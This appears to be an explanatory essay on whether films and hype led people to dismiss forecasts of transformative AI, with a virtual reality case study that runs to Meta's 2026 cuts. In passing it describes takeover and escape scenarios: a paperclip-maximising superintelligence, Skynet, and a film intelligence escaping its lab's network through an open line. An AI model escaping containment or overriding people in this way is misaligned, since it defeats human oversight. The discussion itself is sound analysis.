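# Popular media, hype and the dismissal of ideas about transformative AI

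## The claim, and how hype or fiction could lead people to dismiss an idea

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The most far-reaching forecasts describe a technological singularity, a turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future hard for humans to foresee. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s, and over the same decades it has appeared in films, newspaper headlines and pitches to investors. Some writers argue that this exposure has harmed the idea, because people who met it as entertainment or a fad dismissed it without examining the arguments. Others reply that critics rejected the forecasts for good reasons, or that films and headlines have given the idea more credibility than it deserves.

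The argument underneath the forecasts comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously (reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

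The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for what would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, told a NASA co-sponsored symposium that humans would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers alone, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He also expected critics of machine intelligence to "have good press" for a while, because of limited hardware rather than films. Until computers matched the raw power of a brain, he wrote, it was probably foolish to think that anyone could build a mind's equivalent.

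### The claim in its fullest form

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) gives the most complete account of how popular media could have spoiled the debate. Amnon Eden wrote it for policymakers on behalf of the Sapience Project, a small London think-tank, and paid for the research himself. Three years earlier he had co-edited a volume of essays on the singularity, each with a reply from a critic.

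His argument starts from his finding that every careful account of a singularity has three components. The first is superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The second is acceleration, in which some quantity such as computing power or economic output grows at a rising rate. The third is discontinuity, a break in history beyond which people cannot predict events, much as nobody can see past the edge of a black hole.

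Films replaced these hypotheses with a different story. In *Terminator* a malevolent computer network, Skynet, sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden argued that such films were so popular that the word "singularity" came to stand for a robot uprising. Yet nearly all the serious authors reject the uprising as a fantasy that projects human emotions onto machines, and worry instead that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. Their stock example is a superintelligence programmed to make paperclips, which turns the Earth into paperclip factories without any ill will towards the people living there.

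According to Eden, critics then attacked the film plots as if they were the hypotheses, and some even attributed the plots to writers who had disowned them. As a result, people argued about whether the subject deserved discussion at all. Eden contrasted this with ordinary scientific controversies, where both sides at least agree that there is a question. He cited an American think-tank that had called the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing concern about AI.

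Eden's charge that critics credited film plots to serious authors is persuasive as a description of a confusion, but he gave little evidence that it explains the whole debate. He cited two press articles, one from *The Guardian* and one from *Ars Technica*, and did not count how many critics argued this way. His report also contains support for other explanations. He granted that critics had made many valid arguments, and singled out the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to expect a break in history. He also blamed part of the lost legitimacy on the word "singularity", which covers both a dangerous takeover by machines and a mostly hopeful scenario in which humans enhance their own minds. The computer scientist Toby Walsh does not fit the pattern either. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he quoted Good's definition and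 set out the hypothesis of self-improving machines in its serious form before disputing it.

Advocates of the idea have also used films to draw attention to it. In 2014, Hawking wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It opens with a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and later uses the film's term for the intelligence explosion to explain the concept. The four scientists warned readers against the temptation to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but they also used a science fiction film to attract those readers.

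### Five steps and the evidence for each

Eden's argument is mostly about fiction. A related argument is about hype, meaning public claims about a technology that exceed what it can do at the time. According to this argument, when a boom collapses, people dismiss the long-term idea along with the products. Together, the two arguments form a chain of five steps.

1. A sensational version of the idea spreads. Researchers can test this by counting film plots and news stories, so long as they count the sober versions too. A thousand stories about robot uprisings matter less if ten thousand others explain Good's argument.
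2. Attention to the idea booms and then collapses. Here the evidence has to be a series over time, of articles, investment or research grants, and it has to show a fall in interest in the idea itself and not only in some product that shared its name.
3. People judge the idea by the sensational version or by the collapse. This is the hardest step to observe. An experiment could show a film to some people, picked at random, and not to others, and then ask everyone about the idea. Failing that, there are the reasons that critics gave in print.
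4. They dismiss it. Opinion polls that repeat the same question over the years would show this, as would the decisions of funders and officials.
5. The dismissal is a mistake. Someone has to examine the arguments and compare forecasts with what happened. A single hit or miss settles little, since a well-founded forecast can fail and a careless one can come true.

Dismissal here means setting an idea aside as not worth considering, whether or not for a good reason. Eden and others make a narrower complaint, that people trivialise the idea by treating it as entertainment or fashion and so never examine its arguments. A poll in which few people believe in superintelligence is not enough to establish trivialisation, because belief would also be low if the public had heard the arguments and found them weak.

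Either a film or a collapsed boom could do the damage on its own, but the claim holds only if the misjudgement, the dismissal and the mistake are all real. If sensational versions are certain to spread, and each of these three links has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole claim is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

### Why a collapse or a bad film might discredit an idea

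The sociology of expectations is the study of how shared beliefs about a technology's future affect its funding, development and reputation. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, described it as a shift from looking into the future to studying the effects forecasts have in the present, including whom they persuade and what money they attract.

Brown (2003) explained in *Hope Against Hype* why promises overshoot. People who launch a new field need support from investors, regulators and patients before they have anything to show, and they compete with other fields for that support, so modest forecasts lose out. Problems surface later. Brown drew on the sociologist Harro van Lente, who found that advocates respond to growing doubts by promising more, until they can't keep it up and expectations collapse all at once. Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs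 into people, followed this pattern in Britain. One member of the body that oversaw the field remembered talk of "clinical trials next week". The animal studies went badly, and the drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the leading British firm almost overnight.

Such a collapse can hurt a later or larger idea only if people remember it when they judge that idea. Brown and Michael used the term "retrospecting prospects" for how people recall the futures they once expected, and they showed scientists and patients using those memories to judge new promises. Vinge gave an example in his own lecture. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

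It is less clear how much damage this does. Brown quoted a warning that the public would "soon stop listening" to geneticists who oversold their work, but that was a prediction, and some of his own material is evidence against it. Patients with Parkinson's disease had become sceptical, telling him and Michael that breakthroughs kept vanishing, but they still followed the news closely. The British government pledged £10 million to revive gene therapy only six months after trials were suspended following two cases of leukaemia among patients in a French study.

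The best-known picture of boom and collapse is the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots a technology's visibility against its maturity. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divided it into five phases:

- Technology trigger. A breakthrough, a demonstration or a press release draws publicity, though usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
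- Peak of inflated expectations. Media speculation has carried the technology to its height, and start-ups crowd in while hardly anyone uses the product.
- Trough of disillusionment. Early products let their buyers down, the press turns negative and then loses interest, and suppliers merge or fail.
- Slope of enlightenment. Some firms keep experimenting, and later generations of the product work better. Adoption climbs from below 5% of potential users towards 30%.
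- Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption begins.

Linden and Fenn expected an ordinary technology to take five to eight years to pass through the hype cycle, and a slow one a decade or two. They put artificial intelligence among the slow ones, and listed as a warning sign "a science-fiction-style fascination with the technology" far ahead of its real capabilities. They also called AI a "phoenix", their word for technologies that repeatedly cycle between enthusiasm and disillusionment. These were judgements, because Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, and in the early phases they rely more on the amount of hype than on the state of the technology. Whether real technologies follow the curve is disputed, but Linden and Fenn advised firms not to ignore a technology just because it had fallen short of early hopes.

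Fiction could lead people to dismiss an idea even without hype. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) complain of a "giggle factor". In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Jason Wright and the anthropologist Michael Oman-Reagan traced much of it to bad science fiction. Most people, including many scientists, first encountered the idea of alien life in films with cheap sets and clumsy dialogue. When somebody brings it up, those films come to mind, and the speaker has to prove that the subject is serious before saying anything about it. Such ridicule can cost a field its funding. Congress cancelled NASA's last major SETI programme in 1993, and Senator Richard Bryan celebrated the end of "Martian hunting season", although the programme listened for radio signals from other stars.

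Wright and Oman-Reagan argued for this mechanism but did not measure it. They considered the usual explanation, that the public confuses SETI with flying saucers and alien abduction, and found it insufficient because popular beliefs about crystals and "energy fields" have not ruined the reputation of physics. A similar objection applies to their own explanation. Astrobiology, the study of life elsewhere in the universe, is also associated with films about aliens, yet by their account it is one of NASA's top research priorities. It may escape ridicule because few films are about microbes, or because the ridicule depends on a politician who can benefit from it.

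### Why films and hype might win an idea more belief

Much of the research on media effects predicts the opposite of dismissal. Cultivation theory, introduced by the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross in 1976, holds that long exposure to media portrayals gradually shapes what people believe about the world. *The Relationship Between Crime-Related Television Viewing and Perceptions of the Death Penalty* gives the theory's basic prediction that the more television people watch, the more their picture of society resembles the one on the screen. The theory attributes this influence to repetition, so it requires portrayals that agree with one another. *Optimus Primed* applies the theory to robots, arguing that media supply the mental models people later use to interpret what they see. If so, heavy viewers who have watched hostile robots on screen all their lives should expect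 real robots to be hostile. They would misunderstand the hypothesis about transformative AI, as Eden complained, but they would not dismiss it.

Narrative transportation, the degree to which a person is absorbed in a story, takes effect within a single sitting. *Empowering Stories* describes a state in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all move into the story's world. Green and Appel (2024) discuss reduced resistance to persuasion as one of its possible effects. Viewers absorbed in following the plot have little attention left for arguing with it. According to related theories, viewers who identify with a character also object less to what the story implies, and a story must be consistent and lifelike, but not necessarily true, to have this effect.

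Fiction does not always change what people believe. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) had Belgian volunteers watch a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* about secret elites, hidden military technology and concealed contact with aliens. The volunteers were split by the last digit of their telephone numbers, so that 41 answered questions about conspiracies before the episode and 37 answered them after it. Those who had already watched it believed in conspiracies no more than the others did. A second study with 166 people found no effect either, and an analysis that pooled the two strongly favoured the conclusion that the episode had not raised belief. Nera and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not change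 opinions. None of these results shows that fiction makes people ridicule an idea, which the claim about the singularity requires.

Some film-makers set out to persuade. In *The Future Is Now*, Kirby (2010) coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that works inside a film's story and so shows audiences that it might be possible and desirable. His opening example is *Threshold*, a 1981 film in which a young woman receives a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who was developing such a heart, designed the one on screen. The plot establishes the need for it by dwelling on the shortage of donor hearts. The doctors assure the patient that she will be the same person afterwards, and a close-up of blood flowing through the machine shows that it works. Surgeons in Utah implanted Jarvik's real device in December 1982.

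That sequence is suggestive, but the heart had already been tested in animals when the film came out, and Kirby studied the aims of film-makers and their scientific advisers more than the responses of audiences. He also distinguished these prototypes from "speculative scenarios", such as the voyage to the centre of the Earth in *The Core*, in which film-makers make something they know to be impossible look plausible. Films about superintelligence don't fit neatly into either category. *Terminator* makes machine intelligence look possible by showing Skynet working, but its plot gives the audience strong reasons not to want it. If Kirby's idea applies to such films, they probably make audiences afraid of the technology.

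Hype might also sustain an idea for decades. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that promises of artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, differ from ordinary hype, which is short-lived. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so nobody can check the promise now, and attention and investment keep coming. Vague promises also survive failure better than narrow ones because their backers can redefine them. The argument is close to the reverse of Eden's claim, and like Eden's it is more theory than measurement, because it rests on statements by industry leaders, not on data about who believed them. It also fits some forecasts badly, since Good named a century and Vinge a range of years, both of which can be checked.

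Even if films do make people afraid of AI, others can dismiss that fear because it came from films. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, records two speakers who argued that a century of robot-takeover stories had conditioned the public to see a takeover as the logical next step. They concluded that the fear was a product of culture and not a rational assessment of the risks. But the source of a belief does not determine whether it is true, and appearing in a film does not weaken Good's argument about machines that design machines.

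### How far hype should lower belief

Hype is some evidence against an idea. A sensible person who learns that an idea has attracted a lot of hype may lower their estimate of it, and a small calculation shows by how much.

Suppose that 10% of ideas of a certain kind succeed. The odds of success are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that hype is twice as common among the failures as among the successes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

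new odds = old odds × (share of successes with hype ÷ share of failures with hype)

new odds = 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18

Odds of 1 to 18 are a probability of 1 in 19, or about 5%. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas succeed and 900 fail, and that hype surrounds 40% of the successes and 80% of the failures. Then 40 successes and 720 failures are hyped, so about 5% of the 760 hyped ideas succeed. Hype therefore halves the estimate, from 10% to about 5%, but a 5% chance of an event as large as the one Good described would still be worth investigating.

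If hype is equally common among successes and failures, the fraction in the formula is 1 and belief stays at 10%. For example, if 80% of successes are hyped, the same share as failures, there are 80 hyped successes and 720 hyped failures, and 80 out of 800 is 10%. Hype is then not evidence either way. Gartner's curve is therefore a weak reason for doubt if Linden and Fenn were right that most technologies, including those that end on the plateau, pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. A boom and a collapse would then be nearly as common among eventual successes as among failures, and seeing them should hardly change the estimate.

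Outright dismissal needs far stronger evidence. To bring 10% down to 1%, hype would have to be eleven times as common among failures as among successes. Even if every failure had been hyped, at most about one success in eleven could have been. People may also reach a very low figure by counting the same evidence several times. Someone who starts at 10% and halves the odds four times, for a film, a magazine cover, a company's boast and a falling share price, ends up at odds of 1 to 144, or about 0.7%. That is correct only if each of the four adds evidence that the others don't. If all four reflect the same wave of excitement, the person should halve the odds only about once.

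## Virtual reality: the boom of the 1990s, the bust and the revivals

Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated environment that surrounds its user, usually through a headset with a small screen in front of each eye. It attracted enormous excitement in the early 1990s, but by 1997 the company behind its best-known arcade machines was bankrupt. A popular film released between those dates told the story of a man whom VR helps turn into a superhuman intelligence. If collapsed booms and sensational stories about runaway intelligence discredit serious forecasts, some of the damage ought to be visible in the case of VR, which had both.

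### From the laboratory to the newspapers

The first headsets came out of military and university research. According to the US National Research Council's history *Virtual Reality Comes of Age* (1999), engineers at Bell Helicopter built one that showed a pilot the view from an infrared camera under the aircraft. The camera turned with the pilot's head. In a demonstration with a camera on a roof, someone threw a ball at it and the viewer inside the building ducked.

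At Harvard in the late 1960s, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland and his student Robert Sproull replaced the camera's picture with one drawn by a computer. Their first virtual world was a wire-frame room with a compass direction marked on each wall. The Central Intelligence Agency contributed $80,000, and military and industrial backers added more. Sutherland later recalled that he had no chance of achieving his full vision at the time, but that the vision gave researchers problems to work on for years.

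Jaron Lanier became the technology's best-known promoter. In 1984 he used the profits from his video game *Moondust* to found VPL Research, the first commercial VR company. Atari, a games company that employed several VR researchers, had lost $536 million in 1983, and its research laboratory closed in the video game crash, before most newspaper readers had heard of VR. VR research survived, as most of Atari's VR staff moved to federal laboratories or, like Lanier, won government contracts. NASA hired him to build the DataGlove, which let a computer track the wearer's hand movements.

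In *Situating Cyberspace*, Hayward (1993) traced press interest in virtual reality from *Scientific American*, which put a data glove on its cover in October 1987, to specialist computer magazines and countercultural titles such as *Mondo 2000*. By 1990 *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian* had run major features. ABC News broadcast its first item on the subject that winter, and by 1991 coverage was widespread.

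The claims made for VR were extravagant. Timothy Leary, the 1960s advocate of LSD, starred in a promotional video for a VR project at the software company Autodesk. Lanier imagined a virtual instrument on which a player could improvise a whole city. Hayward argued that by 1991 VR existed as much in its followers' imagination as in fact, so people would compare the real products with the ideal version they already had in mind. The musician Laurie Anderson made that comparison early, saying after her first session that she had felt "trapped in the surface of a TV screen".

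Some believers in virtual reality expected the first firms to fail. EFF's *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace*, written by an enthusiast when VPL and Autodesk still had the market to themselves, predicted that the pioneers would make fatal errors and go bankrupt, and that IBM would then probably move in. It compared these firms to the makers of the Altair and the Osborne, two early personal computers that disappeared even though personal computers as a whole survived.

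Fiction helped to create the excitement, even when it was meant as a warning. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) is set in a violent, polluted future where characters plug their minds into "cyberspace". Many computer enthusiasts read it as a plan for a technological utopia. Gibson complained that scientists and corporate technicians took the technology from his books and missed the criticism. Hayward concluded that such novels had mainly made people want the machines. He relied on interviews and articles by people who were already keen, so he could not say how many other readers Gibson had put off. Still, the reaction he documented is the opposite of what the trivialisation claim predicts.

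### A film about superhuman intelligence

*The Lawnmower Man* opened in American cinemas in March 1992. In the film, a scientist named Lawrence Angelo uses VR and mind-altering drugs to raise the intelligence of Jobe Smith, a gardener with an intellectual disability. Jobe becomes a genius, then acquires telepathy and the power to move objects with his mind. He kills people who have mistreated him and decides to leave his body and spread through the world's computers. He promises that every telephone on Earth will ring at once to announce his birth. Angelo cuts the laboratory computer's connections to trap him inside, but Jobe finds a maintenance line that is still open, and in the last scene the telephones ring. Hayward described this as the birth of "a new superintelligence".

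The plot has much in common with the serious hypothesis. A mind grows rapidly beyond human level, its makers lose control of it, and it escapes through a computer network. Jobe's route to superintelligence is roughly one that Vinge listed a year later, a close link between people and computers. However, Jobe never designs a mind better than his own, the step that drives Good's intelligence explosion. He also wants revenge and worship, which fits Eden's complaint that films give superintelligence human emotions.

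Real researchers were also trying to increase human intelligence with VR, on a much smaller scale. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, called virtual worlds one kind of "intelligence-amplifying" system, which works with a human mind instead of replacing it. In 1990 his group tested such a system on 12 experienced biochemists. Each used a mechanical arm to feel the forces between a drug molecule and its target, and twisted the molecule until it fitted. The National Research Council reported that users came to understand better why a particular drug fitted well or badly. People who knew of VR's link to intelligence only from *The Lawnmower Man* would have had a very misleading picture of this work.

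A misleading picture does not have to lead to dismissal. Kirby, whose idea of the diegetic prototype appeared in the previous section, used *The Lawnmower Man* as one of his main examples of a film that helped a technology. Kirby argued that its computer graphics gave audiences a VR "experience" that no real equipment of the time could provide, and so made them want the real thing. He offered three pieces of evidence:

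- The film cost about $10 million and took $150 million worldwide.
- *Omni*, a popular science magazine, told its readers in 1992 that the graphics showed what virtual worlds might look like in the future.
- The director, Brett Leonard, said that the film's success was crucial in raising venture capital for L-Squared Entertainment, a company he started to develop interactive entertainment.

The box-office figure shows that many people bought tickets, but not why. The distributor sold the film as *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*, and King sued to have his name removed because the film had almost nothing to do with his short story. Some of the audience presumably came for a Stephen King horror film. Kirby cited no survey showing whether viewers left the cinema wanting a headset. The passage from *Omni* is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it quotes a consultant who had worked on the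 film.

Leonard's testimony about the venture capital is more direct, but he is the only witness, and his backers may just have wanted to invest in a director with a hit. The main product Kirby named from this later work is a 3-D dinosaur film for IMAX, released in 1998. Leonard called it the closest thing to immersive VR that a narrative film could offer, but its audience could not interact with it.

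Leonard also described his aims in different ways. He told Kirby that he had wanted to create a "technological mythology" for interactive media. In interviews from when the film was released, which Hayward quoted, he called it "a cautionary tale" in the tradition of *Frankenstein*. He may have meant both, but an argument about what film-makers intend is weak when it depends on the later and more promotional account.

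The film does not fit Kirby's own definition well either, since it says that people who build a diegetic prototype avoid scenes that make the technology look risky. In *The Lawnmower Man*, a sexual encounter in VR turns into a rape that leaves a woman permanently deranged. Kirby acknowledged that the horror scenes had angered many supporters of VR. One detail that Hayward pointed out does support Kirby. A deliberate drug overdose causes Jobe's madness, so a careful viewer could blame the drugs and not the headset.

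Any effect of the film is hard to isolate because it was partly a product of the boom, and public interest might have kept rising without it. Leonard and his co-writer, Gimel Everett, got the idea for their script after seeing Lanier's equipment at an event in San Francisco. The producers combined the script with King's story in 1990, just as the large newspapers were starting to cover VR. VPL's headset and body suit appear in the film as props.

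Kirby had stronger evidence for *Minority Report*, in which a detective played by Tom Cruise sorts computer files with hand gestures. John Underkoffler, an engineer, designed this interface and treated it as a real research project. He developed a complete language of gestures, drawing on sign language and air traffic controllers' signals, and wrote manuals for the actors. He also suggested showing a flaw in the system: when the detective reaches out to shake someone's hand, all his data slides into a corner of the screen. After the film's release, companies asked Underkoffler whether the machine was real and whether they could pay him to build it. He founded a firm, Oblong Industries, built a working version and won a contract from the defence company Raytheon.

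Most of that account also comes from the person who benefited, but unlike the story of *The Lawnmower Man*, it ends with a machine and a customer. It suggests that a film can attract money to a technology when an engineer uses the film to show a specific, useful device. The evidence on *The Lawnmower Man* is too thin to show that it attracted money to VR. It is also far from showing that the film did any harm, since press attention and research activity kept growing for at least two years after its release.

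### The consumer collapse

Consumer products disappointed from the start. The Power Glove, a cheap version of Lanier's DataGlove for Nintendo's games console, failed in the late 1980s. The National Research Council took this as a sign that industry could not yet develop VR without government support.

The arcade machines did somewhat better. The British firm W Industries launched its Virtuality system in 1990 and an arcade version in 1991. In its best-known game, *Dactyl Nightmare*, players stood inside waist-high rings and shot at one another while a pterodactyl swooped down to carry them off. Each eye saw a picture of only 372 by 250 pixels. In 1992 the magazine *Computer Gaming World* reported that users mostly complained about the low resolution and the shortage of software.

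The company, by then renamed Virtuality, tried to enter the home market with a headset for Atari's Jaguar console. Sales were planned for Christmas 1995, but Atari never released the headset. Virtuality went bankrupt in 1997, when about 1,200 of its arcade machines were in use. Two other companies used the Jaguar headset's technology in their own headsets and together sold more than 160,000. The bankruptcy is therefore an imperfect measure of interest in VR. Players were also leaving arcades for home consoles in those years, which would have hurt Virtuality whatever they thought of its headsets.

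Before the bankruptcy, a committee of experts had advised several federal agencies, at their request, on how to spend research money on VR. Its report, the National Research Council's *Virtual Reality* (1995), found that the field had an extremely high "excitement-to-accomplishment" ratio. The committee meant this figuratively and did not quantify accomplishment. Between 1992 and 1994, roughly 12 new books, 4 new journals or magazines and 200 new articles about VR had appeared. A major conference or trade show took place about once a month, and researchers were spending a substantial part of their time visiting one another's laboratories and giving demonstrations.

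The committee also described how a fashionable name can distort a field. The label "virtual reality" was so popular that people applied it to work on remotely controlled machines, a separate field with a longer history. Their accounts of VR left out that field's earlier use of head-mounted displays and played down what flight simulators had achieved.

Despite all this, the National Research Council committee judged that VR had great potential, that the necessary research was only beginning, and that specialists from many disciplines should pursue it vigorously. More than 25 universities, at least 15 federal agencies and over 100 companies in the United States were already involved. The committee's optimism should carry less weight because its members were VR specialists, who had some reason to favour more research on VR. Even so, they complained about the hype and examined the technology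 separately, and the trivialisation claim depends on people failing to do this.

The fall in press interest is harder to date than the failure of the companies. The committee's count of articles stops in 1994, when many were still appearing. Later writers describe a "craze" that ended in failure, but that description doesn't show how far press interest fell or what year the decline began.

### What continued

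Research did not depend on the consumer market and continued after that market collapsed. Federal agencies had paid for most of the early work, and the National Research Council called them the most important source of sustained funding for innovative research in VR and computer graphics. Between 1968 and 1975, the Pentagon's research agency gave the University of Utah $10 million for interactive graphics, and at least 11 companies grew out of that programme. Private firms seldom pay for research that takes more than five to seven years to produce results, and commercial VR had taken about 30.

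Brooks's laboratory shows how a slow project can survive. Brooks set out in 1967 to let chemists feel the forces between molecules. By 1976 his equipment could simulate a table top with seven children's blocks on it, and he estimated that molecules would require a hundred times more computing power. He put the project aside for about ten years, until faster computers arrived, and finished the full system in 1988. Meanwhile one of his main funders, the National Institutes of Health, had cut a programme grant by more than half, but other agencies kept the laboratory going. Both the delay and the cut came before the boom, so public disappointment caused neither.

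By 1999 the National Research Council could cite uses of VR in military training, medicine and industrial design. Car makers were designing new models in fully digital environments. In one set of experiments, a surgeon used combined body scans to plan radiation treatment for a tumour. The Department of Defense expected to spend more than $2.5 billion on modelling and simulation in 1998, and required the developers of new systems to build virtual prototypes.

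These figures make VR look more successful than it was for headset makers. Modelling and simulation covers much more than VR, and the National Research Council counted ordinary home video games with 3-D graphics as simple VR systems. The council's history of VR also appeared in a report on the value of government support for computing, a purpose that favours examples in which public money paid off.

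Brooks used a stricter test in a survey published in 1999, for which he visited VR centres in North America and Europe. He looked for systems that people used routinely for the results they produced, and left out vehicle simulators and entertainment, which were already well established. He estimated that there were more than ten but fewer than a hundred such installations. Five years earlier he had judged that VR "almost works", and he now thought that it barely worked, which was real progress. But even a hundred installations would have been few for a technology that was expected to change everyday life.

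Brooks regarded the hype as only partly harmful. In a later public discussion, Voices of VR's *VR Pioneers Fred Brooks & Henry Fuchs on the History of VR*, he and his colleague Henry Fuchs talked about the overpromising of the early 1990s. They also discussed how the name "virtual reality", which the 1995 committee had found so confusing, had helped to bring researchers together as a community and to explain their work to military funders, which apparently helped them raise money.

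Some loss of attention outlasted the bust. In the early 2000s a British specialist complained that many organisations still did not know what VR was or how accessible it had become, despite a government awareness campaign from 1996 to 1999. By then some practitioners were also calling the technology "interactive 3D". But the specialist also reported that support was stronger than ever among organisations that design products and train staff.

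VR is therefore hard to classify in a calculation like the previous section's, which sorts hyped ideas into successes and failures. In 1999 a maker of flight simulators would have called it a success, but an investor in arcade machines would have called it a failure. Someone who remembered only the arcade machines would have counted VR as a hyped failure, which the evidence did not justify.

### Oculus, the metaverse and the cuts of 2026

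In the spring of 2014 Facebook bought Oculus, the young company that made the Rift headset, for $2 billion. In *The Selling of Virtual Reality*, Nagy and Turner (2019) studied how Oculus then presented VR to software developers, advertisers and the public. VR had failed before, and a clumsy headset on stage at the company's first conferences could remind developers of the Power Glove. They had to decide whether to spend years writing software for a product that might fail again.

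Oculus addressed this memory openly. At its 2015 conference, chief scientist Michael Abrash showed a picture of the Power Glove while discussing future hand controllers and said he was fairly sure it was not the answer. He then replaced it with a picture of the first computer mouse, which Nagy and Turner interpreted as an attempt to link the new product to a better predecessor. The company also avoided some of the risk of a disappointing demonstration by showing optical illusions instead of VR. Abrash used them to argue that human perception is easy to fool and that VR would therefore eventually succeed.

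The episode is a good example of what Brown and Michael called retrospecting prospects, or judging new promises by remembering old ones. Memories of the 1990s made VR harder to sell, but they did not prevent a $2 billion purchase or keep developers away from the conferences.

Fiction also played a part in the revival. In 2016 Abrash told developers how he had come to work on virtual worlds. In the early 1990s he had refused an offer from the game designer John Carmack because he did not want to leave a secure job at Microsoft. Then he read Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), in which people meet in a shared virtual world called the Metaverse. At his next meeting with Carmack he felt he could see the future taking shape, and he left Microsoft. Nagy and Turner compared the speech to a Puritan conversion story and noted that it served to recruit developers, so it is not a neutral record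 of his motives. But Abrash evidently expected developers to accept a science fiction novel as a respectable reason for choosing a career.

Facebook took the idea further in 2021, when it renamed itself Meta and made the "metaverse", a network of shared virtual worlds, its main goal. By the summer of 2026, its headset and glasses division, Reality Labs, had lost nearly $88 billion in total, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet DoNews reported in March 2026 that Meta was laying off several hundred people, some of them from Reality Labs, and continuing to shrink its metaverse business. In May, DoNews reported that Meta planned to cut about 10% of all staff and move 7,000 others to new AI projects.

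The games journalist Steven Mills reported in Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) that Reality Labs had third-quarter revenue of $443 million, 6% less than a year earlier, because Meta had sold fewer Quest headsets. The division lost $4.13 billion in the same quarter, more than nine times its revenue. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would release new VR devices only after "major breakthroughs" and would invest in VR more slowly.

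Meta is still developing VR, and in September 2026 it showed a pair of VR glasses that weigh about 100 grams and connect by cable to a separate small computer. They will go on sale in the spring of 2027 for $1,299.99. *Meta tries to resurrect the metaverse with its new VR Glasses* (Wheatley, 2026) presented them as an attempt to revive the metaverse. Output Lag noted that Meta is advertising them as a personal cinema and a workspace, whereas it sold the Quest as an affordable gaming headset. The Quest range still has more users than any other kind of VR headset, so Meta's VR business, though shrinking, is much larger than that of Virtuality, which left behind 1,200 arcade machines.

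### The missing link to superintelligence

VR fits the first half of the trivialisation claim fairly well. *The Lawnmower Man*, a sensational film about runaway intelligence, reached a large audience, and the VR boom collapsed a few years later. The evidence from the 1990s doesn't support the rest of the claim, however. It includes no one who refused to consider superhuman intelligence because VR had disappointed them or because the film had made the idea look silly. The disappointment it records was with headsets, gloves and arcade games.

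Drawing such a connection would also have been poor reasoning. Consumer VR failed because the pictures were coarse and there was too little software, which has no bearing on whether a machine could design a better machine. At most, those faults are a reason to distrust the people who promoted both ideas.

The nearest thing to a link between disappointment with VR and doubt about AI comes from the 2020s. In *Meta Earnings*, the investment research firm Morningstar observed that investors were doubting Meta's spending on AI after the "scarring" losses at Reality Labs. Disappointment with VR did make these investors more suspicious of AI, but they were questioning whether Meta's managers spend money wisely, and an investor can do that while believing that superintelligence is close. Morningstar itself considered Meta's shares undervalued.

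At Meta, disappointment with VR had the opposite effect. The company had lost more money on VR than any other, and it responded by moving its spending towards AI. When Zuckerberg slowed investment in VR in October 2026, he said, according to Output Lag, that he wanted to put "personal superintelligence" first, using a word that a failed technology boom is supposed to have discredited.

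## Artificial intelligence: booms, winters and the talk of a bubble

Artificial intelligence has been through several booms. An "AI winter" is a period when the field's funding and reputation fall after it fails to meet expectations. These booms and winters test the trivialisation claim more directly than virtual reality does, because some of the people who promised useful machines also promised machines at least as intelligent as humans.

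### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the machine to learn from examples how to sort images. Nobody had built it yet, so he simulated it on an IBM computer. The program classified 100 squares, one at a time, as being on the left or the right, and was correct 97 times.

*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt himself made similar claims, saying that people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. But he disliked an Oklahoma newspaper's headline about a "Frankenstein Monster", and later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".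 The Navy official who funded him defended the publicity, arguing that a government agency has to show the public what it is paying for.

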